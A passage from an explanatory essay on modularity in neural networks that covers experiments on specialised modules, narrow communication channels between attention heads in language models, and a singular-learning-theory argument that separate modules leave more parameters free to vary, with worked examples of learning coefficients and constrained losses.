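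In a transformer, a direction in the residual stream has a separate value at every token position, so one direction can carry 100 numbers in a text of 100 tokens.

### Does a narrow connection produce specialised modules?

In the final version of Béna and Goodman's *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, published in 2025, each half of the network is a group of 25 neurons that receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The digit the network should report depends on whether the two digits have the same parity (both odd or both even). Each half could solve its part by recognising its own digit and receiving just one bit from the other half, indicating whether the other digit is odd.

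Béna and Goodman tested for this division of labour in three ways. They trained separate networks to recover each digit from each half's activations, ablated one half at a time, and measured how similar a half's activations stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied. On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when the Q score was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

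Counting the sending neurons makes this less surprising. If a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves exists, then Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). There are 625 possible connections in each direction. If the existing ones fall at random, the numbers are roughly these:

| Connections in each direction | Q | Neurons that send something across |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.40 | 24 of 25 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 16 of 25 |
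| 1 | 0.498 | 1 of 25 |

A network with a Q of 0.4 is very modular by the usual standard, yet nearly every neuron in each half is a mediating variable. When only one mediating variable is left, Q is less than 0.1 higher. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure.

Training did not discourage the halves from exchanging more than the one necessary bit, and test accuracy rose as connections were added. The timing of the exchange also supports the idea that the halves shared extra information. In networks with many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to affect each other, and it kept falling if the images were noisy, so that each time step brought new information.

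Specialisation was much lower when both halves received both images. It then depended mainly on the size of the halves, appearing when one half was too small to recognise both digits. A half that receives both images can learn about the other digit without a mediating variable. Narrowing the connection between two modules therefore does little to separate their functions if they share inputs, which is a good reason to include inputs in the definition of an interface.

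In networks where each half had its own output, one half often made the final decision while the other supplied context. These networks scored low on the specialisation measures because the deciding half could identify both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this might be a form of specialisation that their measures miss. It resembles one-way dependence, which a two-way ablation test also misses.

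*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* supports the view that a separable task is not enough to make a network form specialised parts. It describes recurrent networks trained on a task with two independent memory channels. Their neurons took part in both channels unless training also penalised the mutual information between two chosen groups of neurons. All these networks are small, and the experimenters chose the two groups in advance, so larger networks might still form specialised parts along other boundaries.

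### Narrow channels between attention heads

Researchers have looked for narrow connections that language models develop in training without anyone designing them. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the main attention heads involved. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads reduce attention to it, and a mover head copies the other name.

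To see which directions connect these heads, Merullo and colleagues started from an existing measure, the composition score. If W₁ is the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream and W₂ is a matrix through which a later head reads from it, the score is

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When each matrix involves only one direction, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. On whole heads the scores were mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

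The signal appeared after a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 of these pieces, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. In one inhibition head, a single piece's score for connection to the mover head was five standard deviations above the head's average. A duplicate-token head was connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces.

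Removing the highest-scoring piece from one inhibition head typically weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%. Moving the output of one piece along its line switched the mover head's attention between the first and the second name, whatever the names were, so the line's direction carries a position in the sentence rather than a name.

Interventions on directions can mislead, however. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it a subspace illusion. Suppose a neuron u varies with the input but affects nothing later, while a neuron r affects later layers but is always zero on real inputs. Patching along the direction u + r transfers some of the variation in u to r. If both neurons start at zero and u is 2 in the run that the patch copies from, the patch sets both to 1. The output changes, even though r carries no information about real inputs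 in normal use.

Merullo and colleagues addressed this by patching the inhibition channel between sentences that differed minimally. On average, the model lost 97.5% of its preference for the correct name, but it switched to the other name only 35% of the time. When they used a direction optimised for the purpose, these figures rose to 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel is therefore a large part of the mechanism, but the results do not show that it is the whole mechanism. They found no such narrow channel in their example of key composition, where one head affects the keys that a later head uses to match positions.

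They also found a limit on how much information a narrow channel can carry. In a second task, the model saw a list of objects, then a shuffled list with one object missing, and had to name the missing object. Varying the inhibition heads' output along three directions moved the mover head's attention from one object to another, and each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. Three unrestricted numbers could in principle distinguish far more positions, so the number of mediating variables alone did not determine the capacity.

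Setting the three directions to suit the correct answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, the unmodified model's level on lists of four. The improvement shows that the channel influences which object the model names. The experimenters supplied the position of the missing object, so they did not test whether the model could find the right setting by itself.

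Later work has found narrow channels in more models. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced which signals make a head attend to a particular token in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. On three tasks, most of the signals used a single direction of the receiving head. Their method removes the most influential signals one by one until attention falls below a threshold, so it finds a small set that is enough to disrupt attention but can miss weaker influences between the heads.

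Many narrow channels can add up to a wide interface. For the task with the two names, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 215 signals between 87 nodes, where a node is a component at one token position. Franco and colleagues also gave the models the same task in several languages. The circuits reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. Counting only the heads, or only the directions found in English, would not reveal this.

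A single head may also take part in several connections. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that different directions within one head of GPT-2 Small have different functions, including separating meanings and marking important entities. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes such channels as gated. Information passes between two tokens only if they jointly activate a matching pair of directions that controls attention and the source token also activates a direction that the head copies. On inputs that don't meet both conditions, the channel carries almost nothing, so an interface measured on a few examples may look narrower than it is.

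Mapping all possible channels at once avoids having to choose examples. Wang (2026) computed the composition score for every pair of components that could affect each other in seven language models, in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Unlike Merullo and colleagues, Wang compared the scores of whole heads with those expected by chance, and found that 70 to 89% of head pairs, depending on the model, differed clearly from chance. Many pairs scored below chance, which means that the later head reads from directions the earlier head writes little to.

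Grouping the strongest connections in GPT-2 Small produced five communities of heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The grouping therefore revealed functional structure that single-head tests had missed, but Wang did not count the variables that pass between this community and the rest of the model.

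Wang also looked for directions that matter to many heads. Deleting two of these directions from the residual stream removed 82 to 96% of the copying ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. It also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, whereas deleting two random directions had little effect on copying or prediction. The two directions therefore seem to belong to a channel that many parts of the model share, rather than one that only the copying mechanism uses.

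Some kinds of information need more than one or two directions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) examines how Llama-3-8B works out a task from examples in its prompt. Patching a low-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream recovered most of the difference between runs with intact and corrupted prompts. Wang cites an estimate that roughly 70 dimensions carry most of the effect of such task information in this model. The patched subspace was at layer 30 of 32, where little of the network is left to receive it, so the result is weak evidence about how narrow the connections are between modules in earlier layers.

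## Why separate modules leave more parameters free to vary

Bushnaq and colleagues base their argument for modularity on the freedom to change a network's weights without changing its function. In the two-module example, removing the connection from module 1 to module 2 leaves y₁ = abx₁ and y₂ = cdx₂, with all four weights equal to 1. Doubling a and halving b then doubles h but doesn't change y₁. Likewise, doubling c and halving d doesn't change y₂, whatever values a and b have.

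### The behavioural loss and its free directions

To measure the freedom, Bushnaq and colleagues compare a changed network with the original. Let θ* be the original parameters, θ the changed ones, and f the network's output. The behavioural loss is

L_B(θ) = (1/n) × sum over the n training inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

This is the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs, so it is zero only if they agree on every training input. It is a tool for studying a finished network, and nobody trains a network on it. If x₁² and x₂² both average 1, the behavioural loss of the unconnected example is

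L_B = (ab − 1)² + (cd − 1)².

A free direction is a way to change the parameters that leaves this loss at zero. There are two here, one along the curve where ab stays 1 and the other along the curve where cd stays 1. Setting a to 2 and b to 0.5 keeps the loss at zero, but setting a to 2 without changing b raises it to 1.

The ordinary training loss would be less suitable for two reasons. A network that confuses sevens with ones can have the same average error as one that confuses threes with eights, so a path of constant training loss may lead to a network that behaves differently. Training also usually stops before the training loss reaches a minimum, whereas the behavioural loss always has its minimum at the original parameters. The behavioural loss is stricter, so it never leaves the parameters more freedom to vary than the training loss does.

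### From volume to a parameter count

Listing free directions one by one is impractical in a large network. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead. It takes all the parameter settings whose loss is below a small cutoff ε and asks how fast their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero. For the losses that the theory covers,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

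The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, because many settings near the solution work almost as well. The whole number m is 1 in simple cases, which makes the logarithm disappear.

Suppose a single parameter w lies between −1 and 1 and has the loss w². The settings with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε. Dividing ε by 100 divides this length by 10, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. Each further parameter that adds its own squared term to the loss raises λ by 1/2, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define the effective parameter count as 2λ, where λ is the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss. In simple cases, this equals the number of parameters minus the number of free ones. In the unconnected example, only the products ab and cd affect the loss, so two rescalings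 of the four weights are free and the effective parameter count is 2.

The count need not be a whole number. With the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4 and the count is 1/2. (For real networks, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate λ at a finite cutoff, because two trained networks are almost never exactly equivalent.)

### Free directions that cross

Two free directions can amount to two free parameters, but they don't always. They do if a network has three parameters and the loss is w₁², because w₂ and w₃ can then take any values, separately or together, and the settings with zero loss form a plane. In a cube that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, the region with loss below ε has volume 8√ε, so the effective parameter count is 1, and two of the three parameters are free.

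With two parameters and the loss w₁²w₂², there are also two free directions at the point (0, 0), since either parameter can change while the other stays at zero. But once w₁ is 0.5, raising w₂ to 0.5 increases the loss to 0.0625. The settings with zero loss form a cross rather than filling the plane. Levine (2026) calculates in *Math for AI safety* that the low-loss area is of order √ε log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The effective parameter count is therefore 1, whereas it would be 0 if both parameters were fully free.

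For two parameters between −1 and 1, four losses compare as follows.

| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Area below ε = 0.01 | Area below ε = 0.0001 | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | whole square | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| w₁² | line | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | cross | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | point | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 2 |

The cross has a larger low-loss area than the line at both cutoffs, but only because of the logarithm. As ε gets smaller, the two areas shrink at increasingly similar rates.

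A simpler method, using second derivatives to count the directions in which the loss curves, gives the wrong answer for the cross. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, points out that all the second derivatives of w₁²w₂² are zero at the centre of the cross, so this method finds no effective parameters, even though the loss depends on both. (RLCT, short for real log canonical threshold, is the mathematical name for the learning coefficient.) An informal explanation in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* contains a similar mistake. For a network with ten parameters in which two one-dimensional valleys of constant loss intersect, it gives an effective dimension of 8 at the intersection. If the loss there is w₁²w₂² plus a squared term for each of the other eight parameters, the effective dimension is 9.

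Bushnaq and colleagues call free directions non-interacting if moving along one leaves the others free. Such directions span a whole subspace, as in the plane. Free directions interact if moving along one can stop another from being free, as in the cross. The loss w₁⁴w₂⁴ is one case in between. It is zero on the same cross, but its effective parameter count is 1/2, so its two free directions count as 1.5 free parameters.

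### The argument for modularity

The argument has five steps:

1. Each module has free directions of its own.
2. If no weights connect two modules, moving along a free direction in one cannot affect the free directions in the other.
3. The freedom of the two modules therefore adds up, whereas interacting modules may have less in total.
4. Training favours solutions with more freedom.
5. Other things equal, training therefore favours modules that interact weakly or not at all.

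We can expect free directions inside a module for several reasons. Suppose two neurons have the same activation on every training input. Each neuron in the next layer responds only to the sum of the two weights it assigns to them, so those weights can change without effect if their sum stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues generalise this to any linear dependence among the activations of a layer. ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs add more free directions, because the network can mix their signals and undo the mixing in the next layer. Every ReLU neuron also has at least one free direction, which comes from rescaling its weights.

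Attention heads always have some freedom too. A head's output depends on the product of two matrices, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes back to it. In GPT-2 Small, the first matrix outputs a 64-dimensional vector, which the second takes as input. Inserting any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and then its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged, which gives 64² = 4,096 free directions per head.

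A third source of free parameters is less dependable. If later layers don't use some direction of a layer's output, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights that write to that direction are zero. The loss may still rise through higher-order terms, as with the cross, so these weights may not be fully free.

With no connecting weights, the behavioural loss is a sum, L₁ + L₂, where L₁ depends only on the parameters of module 1 and L₂ only on those of module 2. Bushnaq and colleagues state that the freedoms then add. Lin (2010) proved the underlying rule, in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, that if two losses share no parameters, the effective parameter count of their sum is the sum of their counts. The proof uses the integral of e^(−NL) over all parameter settings, which shrinks like N^(−λ) as N grows, up to logarithmic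 factors. Since e^(−N(L₁ + L₂)) is the product of e^(−NL₁) and e^(−NL₂), the integral is a product too, and the exponents add. In the example, each module has two weights and an effective count of 1, so the network has an effective count of 2.

Lin also proved that when two losses are multiplied, the product's count is the smaller of their two counts. For example, w₁² and w₂² each have a count of 1, so w₁²w₂², whose minima form the cross, also has a count of 1.

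But interaction can also create freedom. Suppose two modules add the changes u and v to the same output, and the loss is (u + v)². Changing either module alone raises the loss from zero, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it at zero. The effective parameter count is 1, whereas two separate outputs with the loss u² + v² would have a count of 2. A network that uses only one of the parts and ignores the other also has a count of 1, so this doesn't make redundancy better than modularity. How an interaction affects the total freedom depends on the kind of interaction.

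### When the freedoms might not favour modules

The sum rule applies only to networks in which the weights connecting the modules stay fixed at zero. Letting these weights vary may add more free directions, which can interact with the ones inside the modules. Bushnaq and colleagues did not work out how much this changes the total, so they cannot be confident that networks with more separate modules reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage, but they think non-modular solutions might be far more numerous, and the best of them might have both the lowest loss and the lowest effective parameter count.

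The argument also assumes that a task has modular solutions that perform well, and some tasks may not. The two tasks that Saha and colleagues could not separate may be an example, since they share a core computation. If two outputs depend on the same intermediate result, a network with disconnected modules has to compute that result twice, which uses more effective parameters.

Ordinary training may not find a good modular solution even where one exists. Golechha and colleagues had to reward separation during training to get a transformer that added numbers using completely separate weights. This is some evidence against a strong bias toward modules in ordinary training, but it isn't conclusive because their score measures weights rather than effects. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also produces modular networks by adding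 a training penalty, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The claim that training favours freedom comes from a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It starts with a weight for every possible setting and increases the weights of settings that predict the data well. After n examples, the total weight near a solution with loss L per example is roughly proportional to

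e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).

If two solutions have the same loss but one of them has one effective parameter fewer, its λ is lower by 1/2 and the learner favours it by a factor of about √n, or about 1,000 when n is a million examples. Solutions with more parameters free to vary also generalise better. Levine gives the learner's expected error on new data, relative to the best possible predictions, as about λ/n.

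The formula also shows that a small increase in loss can cancel a modular solution's advantage. Suppose the modular solution has 100 fewer effective parameters than a non-modular one, so its λ is lower by 50. With a million examples, this advantage amounts to 50 × log(1,000,000), or about 690, in the exponent. An increase in loss of only 0.0007 per example would cancel it, and with more data, an even smaller increase would be enough.

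The argument also relies on two different losses. Watanabe's theorem concerns the training loss, which measures how well the network predicts the data, whereas the modules' freedom adds up in the behavioural loss. The two agree if the network does its task perfectly, because every parameter setting with the lowest possible loss then computes the same function. Real networks are not perfect, so a non-modular network could have few free directions in the behavioural loss but many in the training loss, along which its function changes while its average error stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the theory needs extending before it applies to real networks.

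Gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning, and Levine describes it as a central open question whether the two select solutions in the same way. The best evidence that they do comes from *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026). The paper models the late stages of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, as diffusion through a porous material. In this analysis, the method's long-run distribution around a solution is approximately a modified Bayesian one that also reflects which parameter settings the process can reach. The result applies to plain stochastic gradient descent with reasonable training settings, and it assumes that a stable long-run distribution exists. Developers usually train language models with other methods, such as Adam, and stop long before any distribution could settle.

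A similar conclusion can be reached without Bayesian learning. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) found that the noise in stochastic gradient descent pulls large networks towards simpler subnetworks with far fewer independent parameters. These subnetworks are sparse or low-rank, meaning they use fewer neurons or fewer independent directions. This supports the idea that training favours solutions that leave more parameters free to vary, but a smaller network is not necessarily more modular.

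Even for a Bayesian learner, it is unclear whether the solutions with the most freedom are the easiest to take apart. Levine poses this as an open problem for a small network that learns addition with remainders. In one known family of perfect solutions, each active neuron handles a single frequency, so a researcher can read the algorithm from the weights. Nobody has shown whether every perfect solution with the lowest learning coefficient has this form. The first case of interest has only five numbers to add and nine hidden neurons.

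### Learning coefficients measured in parts of networks

Researchers estimate learning coefficients by sampling, since they cannot calculate the volume directly in a large network. They draw random parameter settings near the trained ones, with a preference for low loss, and record how much higher the loss is on average. The estimate that *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses is

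estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network),

where a larger β makes the preference for low loss stronger. For the loss w², the samples have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, as it should be. Changing only the parameters of one attention head gives a coefficient for that head.

The samples usually come from a version of gradient descent with added noise. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) warn that existing proofs of why such samplers work depend on assumptions that probably fail when there are many free directions. In their tests, samplers could still recover useful local information in models with up to about 100 million parameters.

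A related measure, susceptibility, describes how a component responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular token in a particular context. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computed it for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used it on Pythia-14M to find 510 interpretable clusters of tokens, half of which matched features from sparse dictionary learning. These clusters group tokens that affect the components in similar ways, but they do not show whether the components have separate free directions.

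In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) come closer to testing the argument. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers, at 154 points during its training. The task was to close nested brackets of several types, and interventions had identified 26 of the 144 components as the circuit for it. Their loss is a behavioural loss that compares a changed model's predictions with the original's, using a measure of difference between probabilities instead of the squared difference. They found that standard samplers moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stayed almost the same.

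In the fully trained model, components with a higher learning coefficient tended to matter more when ablated, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean an identical order). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Across training, the number of directions that the loss constrained barely correlated (0.09) with the growing importance of the circuit's own components. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by having larger effects along directions that the loss already constrained.

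They also found no clear boundary between free and constrained directions. The number of directions counted as constrained kept rising, without levelling off, as they made the test more sensitive. The effective parameter count of a model like this one therefore depends on the chosen cutoff, and which of two networks has more freedom could change with the cutoff.

The most direct test of whether freedoms add used the eight attention heads in the model's first layer. Changing all eight together gave a learning coefficient 5.8% below the sum of their separate coefficients. The two would have been equal if the heads were uncoupled. A lower joint coefficient fits the loss (u + v)², in which two parts can compensate for each other, rather than the cross, in which freedom in one part reduces freedom in the other. However, ablating all eight heads together did far more damage than the sum of their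 separate effects. Nearly additive coefficients are therefore weak evidence that components are separate modules.

Interactions like the cross are harder to detect. When Ji and colleagues changed the weights of single components by about 2.5% of their typical size, a purely quadratic formula predicted the average loss to within 0.04%. The loss w₁²w₂² has no quadratic part at its centre, so interactions of this kind would appear only in the small remainder. Ji and colleagues looked for these interactions in 43 pairs of circuit components by scaling the outputs of both components at once. One measure was the size of the term that contains both changes squared, as in the cross. Over the course of training, its correlation with the interaction effect of ablating both components was 0.16 to 0.19, after controlling for the quadratic part. A second measure, of changes in the output that neither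 component could produce alone, reached 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.05 in control pairs. The shape of the loss contains only a little information about which components interact. All the measurements come from one model, so they cannot show whether a more modular network would have had a lower total count.

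## What follows when one module depends on another but not the reverse

Once a connection joins two modules, some parameter changes that used to leave the network's output the same now alter it. In the two-module example, connecting h to module 2 with a weight w of 0.5 gives y₂ = dg + wh. On the inputs 2 and 5, h and y₁ are 2 and y₂ is 6. Doubling a and halving b still leaves y₁ at 2, but h rises to 4 and y₂ to 7, so this rescaling was a free direction only while the modules were separate. Doubling c and halving d is still free, because it doesn't change g's contribution to y₂ and nothing in module 2 affects module 1.

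### The constrained loss

Bushnaq and colleagues hold the connecting weights at their trained values and ask which free directions of module 1 can never interfere with those of module 2. They answer as follows:

1. Module 2 depends on module 1 only through the mediating variables v₁, …, vₘ.
2. If a change inside module 1 leaves every mediating variable the same on every training input, module 2 receives exactly the values it received before.
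3. Module 2 then behaves as if module 1 had not changed, whatever its own weights are, so its free directions remain free.
4. If the change also preserves module 1's own outputs, it is a free direction that combines safely with any free direction of module 2.

The condition has to hold on every input, because a mediating variable that changed on individual inputs would disturb module 2 even if its average stayed the same. The more independent mediating variables there are, the fewer free directions of module 1 are likely to satisfy it.

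Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If the loss depends on a set of parameters only through a subnetwork's output, then any reversible change to those parameters that preserves this output, called a symmetry of the subnetwork, also preserves the loss. They point out that the condition can fail if the set includes only some of the weights into and out of a neuron, because the rest of the network may then depend on the neuron in other ways. In the example, a and b are such an incomplete set, because h also affects y₂ through w.

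To count the safe directions, Bushnaq and colleagues define a constrained loss for module 1:

L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) × sum over the m mediating variables vᵢ and the n training inputs x of (vᵢ(θ₁*, x) − vᵢ(θ₁, x))².

θ₁ stands for the parameters inside module 1 and θ₁* for their trained values. L₁ is module 1's part of the behavioural loss, so it penalises changes in module 1's outputs. The sum penalises changes in the mediating variables. (The printed formula has v₁ where vᵢ is meant, which would penalise changes in only one of them.) Because every term is a square, the constrained loss L₁,C is zero only if the outputs and all the mediating variables match the original on every input. The extra terms can only shrink the region of low loss, so the learning coefficient of L₁,C is never lower than that of L₁. A weighted version of the penalty accounts for the strength of each connection.

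Only module 1 needs the penalty. Changing module 2's weights cannot alter any activation in module 1, so module 2's loss doesn't need a term to preserve those activations. Module 2 can use its ordinary loss, L₂, which measures how its outputs change when the mediating variables keep their original values. If the dependence ran both ways, module 2 would also need a constrained loss.

L₁,C depends only on the parameters of module 1, and L₂ only on those of module 2. Lin's rule for losses that share no parameters therefore applies, and the two counts add. Each count is twice a learning coefficient, so

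effective parameter count = 2 × (λ of L₁,C + λ of L₂).

### The same function with different amounts of freedom

In the example, h is the only mediating variable. If x₁² averages 1, module 1's constrained loss is

L₁,C = (ab − 1)² + (a − 1)².

Module 1's loss is zero only if a and b are both 1, so its learning coefficient is 1. Module 2's loss is (cd − 1)², and its learning coefficient is 1/2. The effective parameter count is 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3, compared with 2 for separate modules. Only one of the two free directions remains, the rescaling of c and d.

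The full behavioural loss gives the same result. If the inputs are independent and average zero, and w stays at 0.5, this loss is

L_B = (ab − 1)² + (cd − 1)² + 0.25(a − 1)².

Its zero-loss settings form a single curve, along which a and b stay at 1 and cd stays at 1.

Now suppose module 2 receives y₁ instead of h, so that y₂ = dg + wy₁. Doubling a and halving b doesn't change y₁, so it doesn't change y₂ either. The constrained loss becomes (ab − 1)² + (ab − 1)², its learning coefficient falls to 1/2, and the total count is 2 again, with both free directions remaining.

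These two connected networks compute the same function, because y₁ equals h when b is 1. Each has one mediating variable and a connecting weight of 0.5. The choice of mediating variable can therefore matter as much as the number of mediating variables. Using an output of module 1 as the mediating variable adds no new restriction, because free directions already have to preserve the outputs.

### Freedom that the constrained loss misses

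Bushnaq and colleagues state their formula as an equality and do not try it on an example like this one. The calculations that follow are not in their paper, and they show that the formula can miss some of a network's freedom. Suppose h enters module 2 one step earlier, before the multiplication by d:

y₂ = d(cx₂ + wh).

With w fixed at 0.5, module 1's constrained loss is unchanged, with a count of 2. Module 2's ordinary loss becomes (cd − 1)² + 0.25(d − 1)², because d now also scales the contribution of h. Its count is also 2. The formula gives a total of 4, which would mean that none of the four weights has any freedom.

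But doubling a and c while halving b and d changes neither output, so the true count is 3. On the inputs 2 and 5, h becomes 4, but y₁ is still 0.5 × 4 = 2 and y₂ is still 0.5 × (10 + 2) = 6.

Preserving every mediating variable is therefore enough to keep the network's outputs unchanged, but it is not necessary. Module 1 can change a mediating variable without affecting the outputs if module 2 changes to compensate. The formula omits these joint changes because it treats each module separately.

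In general, the formula gives an upper bound on the effective parameter count. Any setting that makes both L₁,C and L₂ zero also makes the behavioural loss zero, but the behavioural loss can be zero at other settings too. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, studies a quantity that equals the effective parameter count when applied to the polynomial equations that hold at zero loss. Jaudon proves that enlarging the set of solutions never increases this quantity. The formula can therefore exaggerate how much freedom a connection removes, which makes separate modules look better than they are.

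Compensation can also occur in nonlinear networks. Zhao and colleagues study layers with more hidden neurons than there are inputs in a batch. When one neuron changes, the outgoing weights of others can adjust to keep their combined output fixed on the whole batch. The same can happen across a module boundary. Suppose there are three inputs, and a neuron in module 2 receives one mediating variable and the activations of three other neurons in its module. If those three activations are linearly independent across the inputs, adjusting their three weights can compensate for any change in the mediating variable, because the neuron has only three weighted sums to restore, one for each input. Large networks usually train on far more inputs than they have neurons in a layer, so they cannot compensate for arbitrary changes in this way. They may still compensate for particular changes, as the joint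 rescaling does on every input.

### Letting the connecting weight move

Training adjusts the connecting weights along with all the others, so comparing networks with w held fixed is somewhat artificial. In the running example, the advantage of separate modules disappears once w is allowed to vary.

With h added to module 2's output and all five weights free to vary, zero loss requires ab = 1, cd = 1 and wa = 0.5. The solutions form a smooth two-dimensional surface. For smooth sets, Jaudon gives the count as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set, here 5 − 2 = 3. The count is also 3 in the unconnected network, where zero loss requires ab = 1, cd = 1 and w = 0, because any other w would let h affect y₂.

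| Network | Formula, w fixed | True count, w fixed | True count, w movable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection (w = 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| y₂ = dcx₂ + wy₁ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| y₂ = dcx₂ + wh | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| y₂ = d(cx₂ + wh) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

When h is the mediating variable, holding w fixed removes the freedom to rescale h without changing the outputs, because w is one of the weights out of h. Letting w vary restores that freedom. For example, doubling a while halving both b and w leaves both outputs unchanged. This is the usual rescaling of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

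How much a connecting weight can undo depends on how module 1 computes the mediating variables. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the changes in one layer that the next layer can reverse:

- **Linear layers:** any invertible mixing of the activations, since the next layer's weights can apply the inverse.
- **ReLU neurons:** a positive rescaling of each neuron.
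- **Tanh neurons:** a change of sign. Rescaling a tanh neuron's input changes the shape of its response as well as the size, so no outgoing weight can restore the original.

Neurons of the same type can also swap places if their weights move with them. Swaps and sign changes are discrete, so they add no free directions. A connecting weight therefore restores less freedom when the mediating variable is a tanh neuron than when it is a ReLU neuron.

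A single connecting weight also cannot undo a change that affects h differently on different inputs. Suppose module 1 multiplies x₁ by a when x₁ is positive and by a separate weight e when it is negative, and y₁ is bh when h is positive and zero otherwise. All these weights start at 1. Without a connection, e can take any positive value without changing the outputs, because y₁ is zero whenever h is negative. With the connection, changing e alters y₂ whenever x₁ is negative, and adjusting w to correct this would change y₂ when x₁ is positive. When all six weights can vary, the connected network has a count of 4 and the unconnected one has a count of 3.

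Separate modules still have an advantage here because module 2 uses an aspect of h that does not affect module 1's own output. The argument for modularity is strongest for this kind of freedom, where h can change without changing module 1's output. Ordinary rescalings support the argument much less because connecting weights can usually undo them.

The built-in freedom to change an attention head's weights without changing its output doesn't favour separate modules over connected ones either. This freedom exists in the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, and Zhao, Walters and Yu describe a similar one in the query and key matrices. If each head lies entirely within one module, both kinds of change stay inside the head and never reach a mediating variable, so they leave the output unchanged whether or not the modules are connected.

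*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* also holds the surrounding weights fixed when measuring the coefficient of a single attention head. This is a sensible way to describe a component in its existing surroundings, but it leaves out changes to the component that changes in other weights could undo. The coefficients may therefore not add up to the coefficient of the whole network, even if measured perfectly.

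### Studying the modules in order

One-way dependence gives researchers an order in which to study the modules. In 1953 Herbert Simon described a procedure for finding such an order in a system of equations. It relies on self-contained sets, which have as many equations as variables and no subset with more equations than variables. *Causal Mechanism-based Model Construction (2013)* explains that the procedure finds the smallest self-contained sets, solves and removes them, substitutes their variables' values into the remaining equations, and repeats. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks (2013)* describes the resulting order as a causal ordering of the equations and their variables.

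For given inputs, module 1 consists of h = ax₁ and y₁ = bh, two equations in two variables (h and y₁). Module 2 consists of g = cx₂ and y₂ = dg + wh, two equations in three variables (g, y₂ and h). Module 1 is self-contained, but module 2 can be solved only once h is known.

A researcher can therefore describe module 1 completely without knowing anything about module 2, and then describe module 2 for given values of the mediating variables.

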